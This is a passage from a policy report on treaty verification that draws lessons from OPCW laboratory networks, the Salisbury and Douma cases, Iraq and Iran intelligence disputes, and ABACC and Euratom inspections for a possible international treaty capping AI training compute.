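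False positives are rare. Regular participants submitted 64 reports in the three tests that ended between March 2025 and March 2026, and only one listed a chemical that was not in the sample. If real samples produced errors at the same rate, and two laboratories made them independently, both would report a false positive in about one case in 4,000. They would report the same wrong chemical even less often. But if someone contaminated the sample before the OPCW divided it, both laboratories would correctly find the contaminant. A second laboratory therefore does not protect against a failure in the first two steps.

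### A small and changing network

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 member states. It had temporarily suspended four of them, so they could not receive real samples. The laboratories' grades suggest that these four were the ones in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2018) lists 22 laboratories in 18 states in April 2018, with one suspended. The number able to receive real samples therefore rose only from 21 to 25.

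All 18 states on the earlier list are still on the later one, and Australia, Brazil, Japan, Norway, Poland and Türkiye have joined them. The list includes governments that rarely trust each other, such as the United States, Russia, China and Iran. If laboratories in rival countries identified the same chemical, the result would be hard to dismiss as one side's invention. However, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on a particular case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether laboratories in rival countries worked on the same one.

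Published test grades suggest which laboratories the OPCW has relied on to analyse real samples. Under its *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that has done this work well can receive an A without taking the next test. In the last test on the 2018 list, seven laboratories in Belgium, Britain, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland received their A this way. At that time, members may have depended on fewer laboratories, from a politically narrower group of countries, than the full list suggests. The 2026 list puts a similar mark beside laboratories in 12 states, including Brazil, China and Iran. If the mark still means the same thing, the OPCW now spreads the work more widely.

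OPCW keeps a separate list of laboratories for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, because these contain much smaller traces and need more sensitive instruments. The samples can show that a person was exposed to a chemical even after it has gone from the ground. OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) requires a laboratory to score two As, or an A and a B, in the last two annual tests. A laboratory can qualify for either list or both, and losing its place on one does not affect its place on the other. In the 2025 biomedical test, 22 regular participants found all four hidden chemicals (OPCW, 2025).

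### How Algeria joined the network and left it

Algeria's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology, the forensic laboratory of its gendarmerie, needed ten years to qualify. OPCW experts assessed it in 2014 and drew up a training plan (OPCW, 2024). Its chemists trained at the Finnish designated laboratory. In 2023 the institute formed a partnership with the German army's laboratory, with European Union funding. The project's length is 41 months, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Algeria strengthens its cooperation with Germany under the banner of OPCW*.

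The OPCW designated the institute in July 2024, and the OPCW's director-general announced that every continent now had a designated laboratory. The institute was the first in Africa to gain the status since 2006, according to OPCW (2024). The OPCW gave it a prize that November.

The institute did less well in the next test, missing one of eight chemicals and getting a B (OPCW, 2025). The long-established German and Spanish laboratories missed the same one. In August 2025, the OPCW gave the institute an F (OPCW, 2025). It correctly identified six of seven chemicals, and only four of the other 15 laboratories that submitted reports identified at least six. But it also reported 2-(N,N-diethylamino)ethanesulfonic acid, which was not in the samples.

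Algeria probably lost its designation because of that false positive. Under the biomedical rules, which follow the general guidelines on this point, a laboratory loses its designation for such an error. The institute did not take part in the next test, and the March 2026 list includes no African laboratory. Without the false positive, the institute would have received a second B in a row and probably been suspended.

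A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there could help to accuse an innocent government of a war crime, which is why the penalty for a single mistake can look harsh. Missing a chemical may let a violator escape, but a second laboratory may still find the chemical. To return, the institute would have to do well in three consecutive tests, which takes more than a year.

Algeria's experience supports Cohen and Levinthal's claim that knowledge accumulates slowly and needs steady investment. The laboratory spent a decade qualifying and apparently lost its place after 13 months, with more than a year of the German project left. But it kept its equipment and chemists. The OPCW planned to hold a course on maintaining laboratory equipment with the institute in December 2025 (OPCW, *Laboratory Equipment Maintenance Course for French-Speaking Member States in the Africa Region*, 2025).

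Other African laboratories are getting closer to designation. Nigeria's food and drug agency identified one of eight chemicals in the test that ended in March 2025, five of seven in August and six of seven in March 2026. Britain has funded a project since 2019 to establish a designated laboratory in Africa, and six Kenyan and Nigerian chemists spent a week practising how to prepare samples and write reports (OPCW, 2024). Laboratories from Kenya and Tanzania and a second one from Morocco took the latest test on a trial basis, and the Moroccan one identified all seven chemicals.

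### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified it as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union developed. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Porton Down was a designated laboratory, but it belonged to the government making the accusation, so Britain invited the OPCW to check the laboratory's work.

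The inspectors collected environmental samples and drew blood from the Skripals and a police officer who had fallen ill. They checked the patients' identities against official photographs and kept the blood under their own chain of custody. They also took portions of Britain's samples for comparison. The OPCW's public summary, dated 12 April, reported that designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found it very pure. The full report, which went to all members, named the chemical. Neither the chemistry nor the OPCW's mandate allowed the inspectors to determine who had used it.

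Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to be quoting the Swiss designated laboratory at Spiez. He said it had found BZ, an incapacitating drug that the United States and Britain had once possessed, as well as a suspiciously fresh Novichok. If that were true, the secretariat would have left out a finding that pointed away from Russia.

The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered at a Council meeting on 18 April that the chemical had not come from Salisbury and that the OPCW's own laboratory had put it into a control sample to test the analysts. The chemical was 3-quinuclidinol, an ingredient of BZ, and both laboratories that received the control had correctly found it.

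This explanation is convincing because it matches a procedure the members had already approved. Under the 2015 guidelines, the OPCW sends out control samples with added chemicals alongside the real samples. The same ingredient, 3-quinuclidinol, was one of the seven hidden chemicals in the test that Algeria failed in 2025. A diplomat could have recognised the flaw in Lavrov's argument without a laboratory, but only if someone on her staff knew how the OPCW tests its analysts. She would still have had to trust the secretariat about what was in that control sample.

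The dispute also exposed the laboratories to espionage, so a state that hosts a designated laboratory has to protect it as well as pay for it. On 13 April the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car. Dutch officials later reported that the men had planned to travel on to Spiez.

The Council was already politically divided. On 4 April Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain. Six members voted for it, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. The OPCW did not report any designated laboratory's findings until eight days later, so they could not have influenced those votes.

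### Douma

Three days after that vote, an attack killed 43 people in Douma, a Syrian town under siege by government forces. The OPCW already had a fact-finding mission for Syria, whose task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. Its inspectors first reached the site two weeks later. Witnesses supplied some of the samples, so the OPCW's chain of custody for those began only when it received them.

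The mission reported in July 2018 that laboratories had found various chlorinated organic compounds but no nerve agents. In its final report in March 2019, it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. This case is harder to prove than Salisbury because chlorine gas disperses quickly and leaves only the compounds it forms with other materials. Some of these compounds can also come from ordinary sources such as bleach.

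Two inspectors disagreed with the report. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied two gas cylinders that the mission found in damaged buildings. In an assessment that leaked in May 2019, he judged it more likely that someone had placed them there by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would mean the attack was staged. Brendan Whelan, who had worked on an early draft, objected that the managers had altered its conclusions. He argued that the laboratories had found the chlorinated compounds only in trace amounts, and that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms.

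The OPCW replied that the mission had consulted independent engineering experts, whose work supported the final report. An inquiry in February 2020 found that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had played only a minor supporting role, and that Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did much of its analysis. Fernando Arias, the director-general at the time, said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Critics, including the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, wanted the organisation to hear the dissenting inspectors openly. Their request was reasonable, because the inquiry investigated leaks of confidential information and did not re-examine the science.

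In 2018, OPCW members created a separate team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In January 2023, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. It had reviewed 70 environmental and biomedical samples and 66 witness statements. It had also considered whether someone staged the attack but found no evidence of this. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

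Considerably more evidence supports the official account, but the members received that evidence from the organisation whose work was in dispute. More designated laboratories would have helped only a little, because the two sides disagreed mainly about how cylinders break through concrete, what doses cause which symptoms, and how much of a compound occurs naturally. To judge these questions, a state would have needed an engineer and a toxicologist as well as a chemist.

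### What a member without a laboratory can check

A member can check a good deal on paper. The full report describes the methods, and a university chemist can judge whether a spectrum supports an identification. The OPCW also maintains reference data, and its index of notes from early 2026 lists a January release of its Central Analytical Database. The chemist could compare the laboratories' results and ask whether they analysed the control correctly. She could also consult the published grades, but she would not know which laboratories had worked on the case.

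Members other than the inspected state cannot repeat the analysis of a sample, because the secretariat controls what is left of it and the convention gives them no right to a portion. If one of them doubts the result, it can ask the secretariat to consult another designated laboratory, but it cannot choose the laboratory or send the sample itself.

Taking the official tests gives a country some of this expertise even if its laboratory never qualifies. According to Atas, the tests also train laboratories and check national preparedness. A laboratory graded C has shown that it can identify and document more than half of the chemicals, which is probably enough to ask good questions about someone else's report. This may be a better aim for a small member than designation, which depends on unbroken success in the tests. The member could keep a few chemists in practice at its customs or food safety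 laboratory.

Votes give only indirect evidence of whether such knowledge matters. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Iran and India voted against, and each had a designated laboratory for environmental samples. At most 15 other states had such a laboratory, so at least 67 of the 82 supporters had none. These supporters voted to give the secretariat more power even though they would have little means of checking its conclusions.

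In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, after the new team attributed three attacks in 2017 to the Syrian air force. A government might have abstained because it could not judge the evidence or because it wanted to offend neither Russia nor the West, and the vote count does not show which. But states with excellent laboratories voted on opposite sides in 2018, so technical skill does not ensure agreement.

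### Accredited centres for AI

An AI treaty could copy the convention's network of laboratories. When inspectors obtained a training record, the secretariat would send the same segment of it to several accredited centres. Each centre would re-run the segment separately, as in Shavit's scheme, and report its result to the secretariat. The secretariat would also send control segments whose results it already knew.

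Some of this would be easier for AI than for chemistry. The secretariat could copy a digital record exactly, so the sample would never run out and every centre would receive identical material. It could also test the centres far more often. A chemical laboratory that takes one official test a year has to identify only seven or eight hidden chemicals. An AI centre could check hundreds of short segments from small models, some genuine and some forged. If it raised no false alarms on 300 genuine segments, the secretariat could be 95% confident that the centre's false-alarm rate was below 1%.

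The computing would be manageable. In the delegate's case, a thousandth of the disputed run is about 10^23 FLOP, or 58 minutes on the original 50,000 chips. A centre with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat it in three days. A state without AI developers might host such a centre if it could buy the chips and hire people to operate them. But a run on those 1,000 chips could also exceed the strictest proposed cap within about a month, so the centre would need inspections of its own.

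Secrecy is a much greater obstacle. A foreign laboratory would not have learned how to build a better weapon from a Salisbury blood sample, but anyone who copied a training record would have something close to the finished model. American companies would not send their records to a Chinese centre, nor Chinese companies to an American one. The attempted break-in at the OPCW suggests they would be right to worry about centres in small states too.

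The analysts would therefore have to go to where the record is kept. Teams from several accredited institutions could use the trusted cluster in turn, running their own test programs and leaving with only a verdict. This would protect the secrets, but all the teams would depend on the same machines. If someone had tampered with the cluster, the teams could all reach the same wrong answer, as two chemical laboratories would if someone had contaminated the sample before the OPCW divided it.

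Accreditation would also go out of date faster. A nerve agent's mass spectrum doesn't change, so a chemist's experience and reference data remain useful for decades. But training software and chips change every year or two, and each time the centres would need new tests to determine how closely a re-run should match the record. A centre that fell behind might reject an accurate record, and a treaty body that copied the OPCW's rules would then remove it, as the OPCW apparently did with Algeria. It would be more sensible to suspend the centre and offer it a new test within weeks, since test segments would cost little to prepare.

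Even perfect centres could judge only the material they received. In the delegate's case, they could run the declared model on a sample of the customers' logged requests and check that it gives the logged answers. If all the centres confirmed the match, the delegate could be confident that those entries were genuine, but she would still need the inspectors to establish that the log covered all 50,000 chips for the whole 40 days.

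## What happens when the evidence comes from a great power's intelligence service?

Inspectors can visit a secret site only if someone tells them where to look, and the governments that know are often great powers with their own reasons for sharing the information. In the best-documented example, the United States tried in early 2003 to persuade the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American and allied troops invaded Iraq on 20 March. The search that followed found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programme to make them.

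### American claims and inspectors' findings

The UN Security Council had sent inspectors back into Iraq in November 2002. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while UNMOVIC, a UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented American intelligence to the Council. He used intercepted calls, satellite photographs and defectors' accounts, and described his claims as "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", according to the Council's verbatim record, *The situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (2003).

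His most technical claim concerned high-strength aluminium tubes, which Iraq had tried to buy from 11 countries. Powell said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He acknowledged that other experts agreed with Iraq that the tubes were for rockets. But he argued that Iraq's specifications were far more precise than American ones for comparable rockets, and had become stricter from batch to batch.

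The IAEA tested this claim in Iraq. Its inspectors obtained samples, design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed Iraqi staff. On 7 March the agency's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except copying a rocket. The records also showed why the specifications had changed. According to a meeting summary by the United Nations (2003), Powell replied that a European country had supplied evidence that unguided rockets did not need such precision. He also reminded members that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, when it had a large one.

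The US Senate's intelligence committee agreed with the inspectors in 2004, concluding that the information available to American agencies before the war had indicated that the tubes were for rockets. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy had said so at the time, but a delegate listening to Powell could not tell that the dissenters included the people who knew most about the subject.

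A claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was discredited more quickly. It rested partly on documents that appeared to show a sale agreed between 1999 and 2001. The United States gave them to the IAEA in February 2003, and ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. Someone with no nuclear expertise could have noticed this error, but only with access to the letter.

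American officials already had doubts about the documents. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a now-declassified memo written four days after ElBaradei's statement, does not dispute his conclusion. It records that the documents came from a foreign government and that the United States expressed concern about their accuracy when it passed them on. President Bush had given no such warning in January when he told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

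Powell also showed photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji. He said Iraq had removed chemical weapons from its bunkers before inspectors arrived on 22 December, and suspected that someone had warned the Iraqis. UNMOVIC reported that its inspectors had seen no convincing evidence at any site that Iraq knew they were coming. Blix told the Council on 14 February that the two photographs had been taken several weeks apart and could just as easily show routine activity.

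Powell cited four human sources for his claim that Iraq made biological weapons in lorries and railway wagons. But a US presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the information about these mobile factories came from one of the four, a defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American agencies had not properly vetted. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied. American defence intelligence had warned others in the US government in May 2002 that another of the sources was unreliable.

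### What the undecided members could check

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a new resolution that would give Iraq until 17 March to comply. The resolution needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. Bulgaria was ready to support it, and Democracy Now! lists six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The sponsors therefore needed five of those six.

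These governments had little hope of judging the satellite photographs, which Powell said were hard for him to interpret and required experts with years of experience. But they could check his account of the intercepted calls, because he played the recordings and showed translations. In one call, an Iraqi officer tells another that headquarters had ordered him "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" for forbidden ammunition. Powell repeated the order as "to clear out all of the areas" and added an instruction to make sure nothing was there. Neither phrase was in the translation on the screen. An order to inspect fits a government trying to comply at least as well as one trying to cheat. Any delegation could have found this discrepancy by comparing two passages in the meeting record.

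In public, the undecided members mostly asked the inspectors to examine the American material. Cameroon's minister wanted the inspectors to have time to study and verify it. Pakistan's minister said their report should be the essential basis for the Council's judgement. Angola's minister called the intelligence "compelling" but still wanted inspections to continue. RFE/RL (2003) reported the next day that the presentation had deepened members' unease about Iraq but had not immediately changed their positions on the use of force.

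By 7 March, UNMOVIC had reported more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, and the IAEA had reported 218 at 141 sites. The undecided members still criticised Iraq for cooperating late and reluctantly. But Pakistan's ambassador saw no imminent threat to peace and argued that delay would do much less harm than war. Mexico's ambassador later deplored "the path of war" and praised the strength of the inspections, according to the Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation.

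Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, seems to have made up his mind without waiting for the inspectors. *El «NO» de Ricardo Lagos a la invasión de Irak en 2003* (Bywaters, 2014) reconstructs the decision from interviews with Lagos and his advisers. Lagos thought the evidence inconsistent and believed that Washington would go to war anyway. He compared Powell's speech with the one the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson gave the Council in 1962, when Stevenson displayed photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and found that Powell's lacked a conclusive finish. American intelligence officers brought evidence to Santiago on 24 February, but they had already shown it to Chile's UN ambassador. Chilean officials also understood from their American counterparts that a vote against Washington could endanger a trade agreement that had taken more than a decade to negotiate.

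Bywaters warns that later events may have influenced these memories. If they are accurate, Lagos reached the right conclusion by asking whether the argument was coherent, which requires no technical facilities. But a sceptical president using the same method in early 1991 might have dismissed a true allegation about Iraq's nuclear programme. A Chilean quoted in a University of Denver magazine said that Chile would have accepted the use of force if someone had shown that the weapons existed and if Iraq had been given more time to meet strict tests. The sponsors never put their resolution to a vote.

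### How spying damaged the inspections

The undecided members could rely on UNMOVIC partly because the UN had designed it to be more independent than its predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them. The United States flew U-2 spy planes for it, and several countries supplied intelligence.

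Some of this help worked well. In June 1991 American intelligence led inspectors to a convoy of lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors had already taken photographs. In 1995 a tip, reportedly from Israel, led UNSCOM to the companies that had sold Iraq growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. Their sales records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes, far more than its hospitals could have used. That July Iraq admitted producing biological weapons agents.

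The cooperation gradually became harder to distinguish from spying. From 1996 UNSCOM teams carried hidden receivers to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi units that they suspected of moving weapons. The commission needed the United States, Britain and Israel to decode and interpret the recordings. The Iraqi units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, later complained that the United States had taken over the operation and shared little of what it learned.

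In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American agencies had gone further and, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had allowed anyone to use the commission for spying. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. Iraq had obstructed inspections from the beginning, so the spying was not the only reason, but it gave the government an argument that other states found hard to dismiss.

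The absence of inspectors also left a gap in the evidence. Blix said in March 2003 that he had much less information about the years after 1998 than about earlier ones. American and British agencies had the same problem and relied on defectors and assumptions.

When the Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, it required the staff to be international civil servants. Blix also decided that governments could give his commission intelligence but would receive none in return. Even so, Iraq's vice-president accused the new inspectors of espionage. Inspectors in a data centre would probably face the same accusation, especially if one government had supplied their power meters and network taps and could have rigged them.

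### Evidence that Iran was not allowed to keep

Even a secretariat that keeps its staff honest may be unable to show where its evidence came from. In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA a set of documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on explosives and on a missile warhead that could carry a nuclear bomb. When the agency asked Iran to explain them, Iran called them forgeries but accepted that some of the details were accurate, saying these concerned civilian or conventional military work.

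The IAEA reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Supplier governments understandably impose such restrictions, because a document's layout or handwriting can reveal who leaked it. But the restriction deprived Iran of the best means of exposing a forgery. If the IAEA had been unable to examine the Niger letters freely, it might not have noticed the wrong minister's name.

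The agency tried to compensate by collecting evidence from elsewhere. By November 2011 it had more than a thousand pages of documents, information from more than ten member states, and its own findings from purchase records, satellite images and interviews. It judged the material credible overall. Its board then voted 32 to two, with one abstention, for a resolution expressing concern. Most of the 32 governments in favour could not authenticate the originals, so they relied on the secretariat's judgement and, in some cases, on briefings from allies.

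In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that diplomats linked to the same investigation. Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, pointed out that its figures were wrong by a factor of about a million. The error did not settle whether the graph was genuine, because a careless Iranian scientist could have made it as easily as a forger. Outsiders found the error only because someone had leaked the graph.

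In its final assessment in 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had done some further work until 2009. The effort had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. The main allegation was therefore largely right, although Iran continued to reject it.

### A satellite agency for everyone

Long before these disputes, France had proposed a way to make states less dependent on great-power intelligence. In May 1978, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told the UN General Assembly that the world needed an international satellite monitoring agency. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced reconnaissance satellites, so every other government had to accept what they chose to reveal. The agency would have monitored compliance with arms agreements, observed crises and shared its findings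 with its members.

A UN group of experts studied the idea and reported in 1981 that it was technically feasible and that international law did not prevent it. The experts recommended that the agency start with a centre where its own analysts interpreted images from other countries' satellites, then build ground stations to receive data directly, and finally launch its own satellites. They estimated that even with its own satellites, the agency would cost well under 1% of the world's annual military spending. That spending was roughly $500 billion, so the agency would cost well under $5 billion a year.

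Both superpowers opposed the plan. American officials doubted that an international body could agree on what sensitive images meant or keep them secure. The Soviet government argued that verification should belong to the parties to each treaty. The plan probably failed because of their opposition, since only they could supply the images needed for the first stage and no other group of states offered to pay for the third. The Soviet Union changed its mind and proposed a similar agency in 1988, but by then France was developing its own military satellites. In the early 1990s, Western European countries opened a shared centre in Spain for interpreting satellite images, and it now belongs to the European Union.

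France returned to part of the idea in February 2003. Its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, proposed a centre that would collect intelligence from several governments and pass it to the inspectors in real time. He also offered French reconnaissance aircraft, and Russia offered a plane. The war began before anyone had built the centre.

The first stage would be much easier today because satellite images are sold commercially. Members of an AI treaty could pay for a small team of analysts and share its work, though they would still need other sources for what the images don't show.

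### Testing an allegation about a hidden data centre

Suppose the United States tells the treaty board that another party has hidden 20,000 H100-equivalents in a disused factory and is using them for a run above the 10^26 FLOP cap. It presents a satellite photograph, a summary of an intercepted call and the account of an unnamed engineer. The delegate's government has no agents in the accused country. The cases of Iraq and Iran suggest what the delegate's government should ask for.

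Most importantly, the allegation must contain something that inspectors can test. They can check an address or a claim that the building draws 20 MW through a new substation, but not a statement that the accused government "continues to pursue prohibited training", because it includes no location. The inspectors would also need to arrive quickly. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would take about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, but the owner could remove them much sooner. In standard eight-chip servers of about 130 kg each, they would weigh about 325 tonnes, or 16 loads for a 20-tonne lorry.

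Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find traces of nuclear material after the equipment has gone. In 2019, inspectors sampled a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran that Israel had told the IAEA about. Someone had apparently emptied the site, but the samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Chips leave no comparable residue. Inspectors could still look for transformers, cooling pipes and heavy cables, and ask the electricity company for its records. These would show that the building could have housed a data centre, but not what any chips had computed.

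A second supplier helps only if its information has a separate origin. Suppose the delegate initially gives the allegation a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a report like the American one is three times as likely to appear if the data centre exists as if it does not. The report therefore raises her odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. An equally good and independent report from India would raise them to 9 to 4, or 69%. If both governments had relied on the same engineer, the second report would add nothing and she should stay at 43%. An audience can easily mistake this kind of repetition for confirmation, as the Curveball case shows.

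If inspectors found nothing, her estimate would fall, but a real site would still be possible. If they had a 20% chance of missing a real site, finding nothing would lower the odds after two independent reports from 9:4 to 1.8:4, or a 31% probability. Powell's reminder about 1991 was therefore a fair objection. But the more sites inspectors visit on such tips without finding anything, the less weight the next tip deserves.

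The delegate also needs access to the underlying data. A full photograph with its date and coordinates would let her ministry buy another image of the same place and compare the two. If publishing the engineer's testimony would endanger him, the secretariat could question him privately and tell the board how he knew what he claimed. The accused government should at least see enough to offer a specific explanation. The IAEA did something similar in February 1993, when it showed its board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency had already found, from its own samples, that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, so board members did not have to rely on the photographs alone.

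### Could inspectors manage without intelligence?

Many officials would object that these conditions ask too much of the states that supply intelligence. A government that has to reveal its sources may say nothing, and a secretariat without such help might find very little. Inspectors searched Iraq's main nuclear sites in 1991 and, as Powell told the Council, found no sign of a weapons programme until a defector exposed it. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French intelligence exposed another at Fordow in 2009. The IAEA learned of a suspected Syrian reactor only in 2008, months after Israel bombed it.

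This objection is probably even stronger for AI, because undeclared data centres are hard to find from outside and leave nothing like the uranium particles at Turquzabad. If a treaty barred inspectors from using intelligence supplied by its members, they could in practice check only the sites that governments chose to declare.

But a secretariat that depends on a few intelligence services will also look mainly where those services want it to look. The United States would be unlikely to report a secret American data centre, or one belonging to a close ally. About a dozen countries gave UNMOVIC potentially relevant information, when the UN had 191 members. An AI secretariat could try to draw on more countries by asking smaller states for customs records, electricity data and the names of people willing to talk. Malaysia or Singapore might know about a diverted shipment that didn't appear in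 any satellite image, and that information could lead the secretariat to sites that a great power would prefer to leave alone.

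## Could neighbouring states check each other, as under ABACC and Euratom?

Brazilian and Argentine engineers have inspected nuclear plants in each other's countries since 1992. Neither country had reconnaissance satellites when the inspections began, and ABACC, the agency that organises them, costs about $5 million a year. Six Western European countries went further in 1957 by giving nuclear inspection to a common institution, Euratom, which now covers all 27 members of the European Union. States that host data centres could copy either arrangement to show other governments what happens inside them.

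### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In the 1970s Brazil and Argentina were quarrelling over dams on the Paraná River, and their military governments were expanding nuclear programmes that worried the United States. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how their engineers began to cooperate. From the mid-1980s a joint technical group met every month, alternating between the two countries, to design a single accounting system for both countries' nuclear materials. In July 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. They joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, only later in the decade.

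The system resembles a company's stock-keeping. Each plant reports its nuclear material, and inspectors check the balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 518 kg, 2 kg are missing. Inspectors judge whether measurement errors could explain the gap. They audit the books, weigh containers, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that earlier teams left. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse a Brazilian sample, or the reverse.

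ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a permanent staff of six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, supported by 11 other people. The inspectors keep their jobs in the nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions, always in the other country. In 2024 it used 55 of the 100 available inspectors (53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines). They worked a total of 543 days, 387 of them in Brazil, where the transfer of spent fuel at one power station required inspectors to be present almost constantly from April to September. For 2025, ABACC lists 98 inspectors, 119 inspections and 75 facilities under its safeguards.

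The available budget figures are older. ABACC's *Annual Report 2015* (2017) reports a budget of about $5 million for a year with 110 inspections, or about $45,000 per inspection including overheads. Dunlap cites the same total from a 2018 statement and reports that the two governments share it equally.

New ABACC inspectors need little extra training. In October 2026, ten Argentines took ABACC's general course in five days. One of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that IAEA inspectors may not know a plant's technology in detail, whereas ABACC sends people who do. This is the prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal wrote about, and Brazil and Argentina had spent decades acquiring it before ABACC existed.

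### What Brazil hid at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Its centrifuges would enrich uranium to about 5% for power stations, but the operator of such a plant can reconfigure it to make material for bombs. IAEA inspectors who visited that spring found parts of the equipment behind panels. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Brazilian officials claimed that their centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors would copy them. Instead of showing inspectors all the equipment, they offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

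Those tests would reveal an ordinary theft from the declared stock. They might miss an extra pipe that bypassed the measuring points and let the operator feed in undeclared uranium and take out the enriched product. Some observers also suspected that the panels concealed the origin of the machines. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentioned persistent rumours that Brazil had covertly acquired a German or Pakistani design. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in Science, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran.

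In October Brazil let the inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves while other components stayed hidden. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA accepted a deal that ended the dispute. Arms-control specialists call this arrangement managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let inspectors check compliance with a treaty while protecting other secrets. Inspectors could check the pipes for unexpected connections without learning how the centrifuges worked. The plant opened in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*. In December 2025, six inspectors from ABACC and six from the IAEA did part of a joint training course there.

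A data centre's operator could make a similar bargain by showing inspectors the cables and switches but not the models or data. Resende also showed a limit of inspection by neighbours, because Argentina's confidence in ABACC would not have satisfied governments that wanted the IAEA's own inspectors to look. Brazil was discussing safeguards for the plant with both agencies, according to EBC's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004).

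### Inspectors who work for the European Commission

Euratom's inspectors are officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Euratom treaty gives them direct power over companies. At any time, they may enter any place, see any data and question anyone whose job involves nuclear material. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also take nuclear material away from an offender or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it used this last power against a German fuel manufacturer that had sent uranium to the United States in containers it believed were empty. The inspectors check France's power stations but not its warheads, because material for military use is exempt.

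The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) also requires operators to declare each installation's basic technical characteristics in advance, along with any later changes and a general description of the site. It replaced rules from 2005 that, according to the European Commission's *New Euratom safeguards regulation apply 6 July 2025* (2025), had gradually become less effective, mostly because the technology and the industry had changed. The Commission evaluated the old rules in 2022, proposed new ones in 2023 and applied them in July 2025. AI inspectors could not wait three years for new rules, because if the largest training runs double in size every six months, they grow 64-fold in that time.

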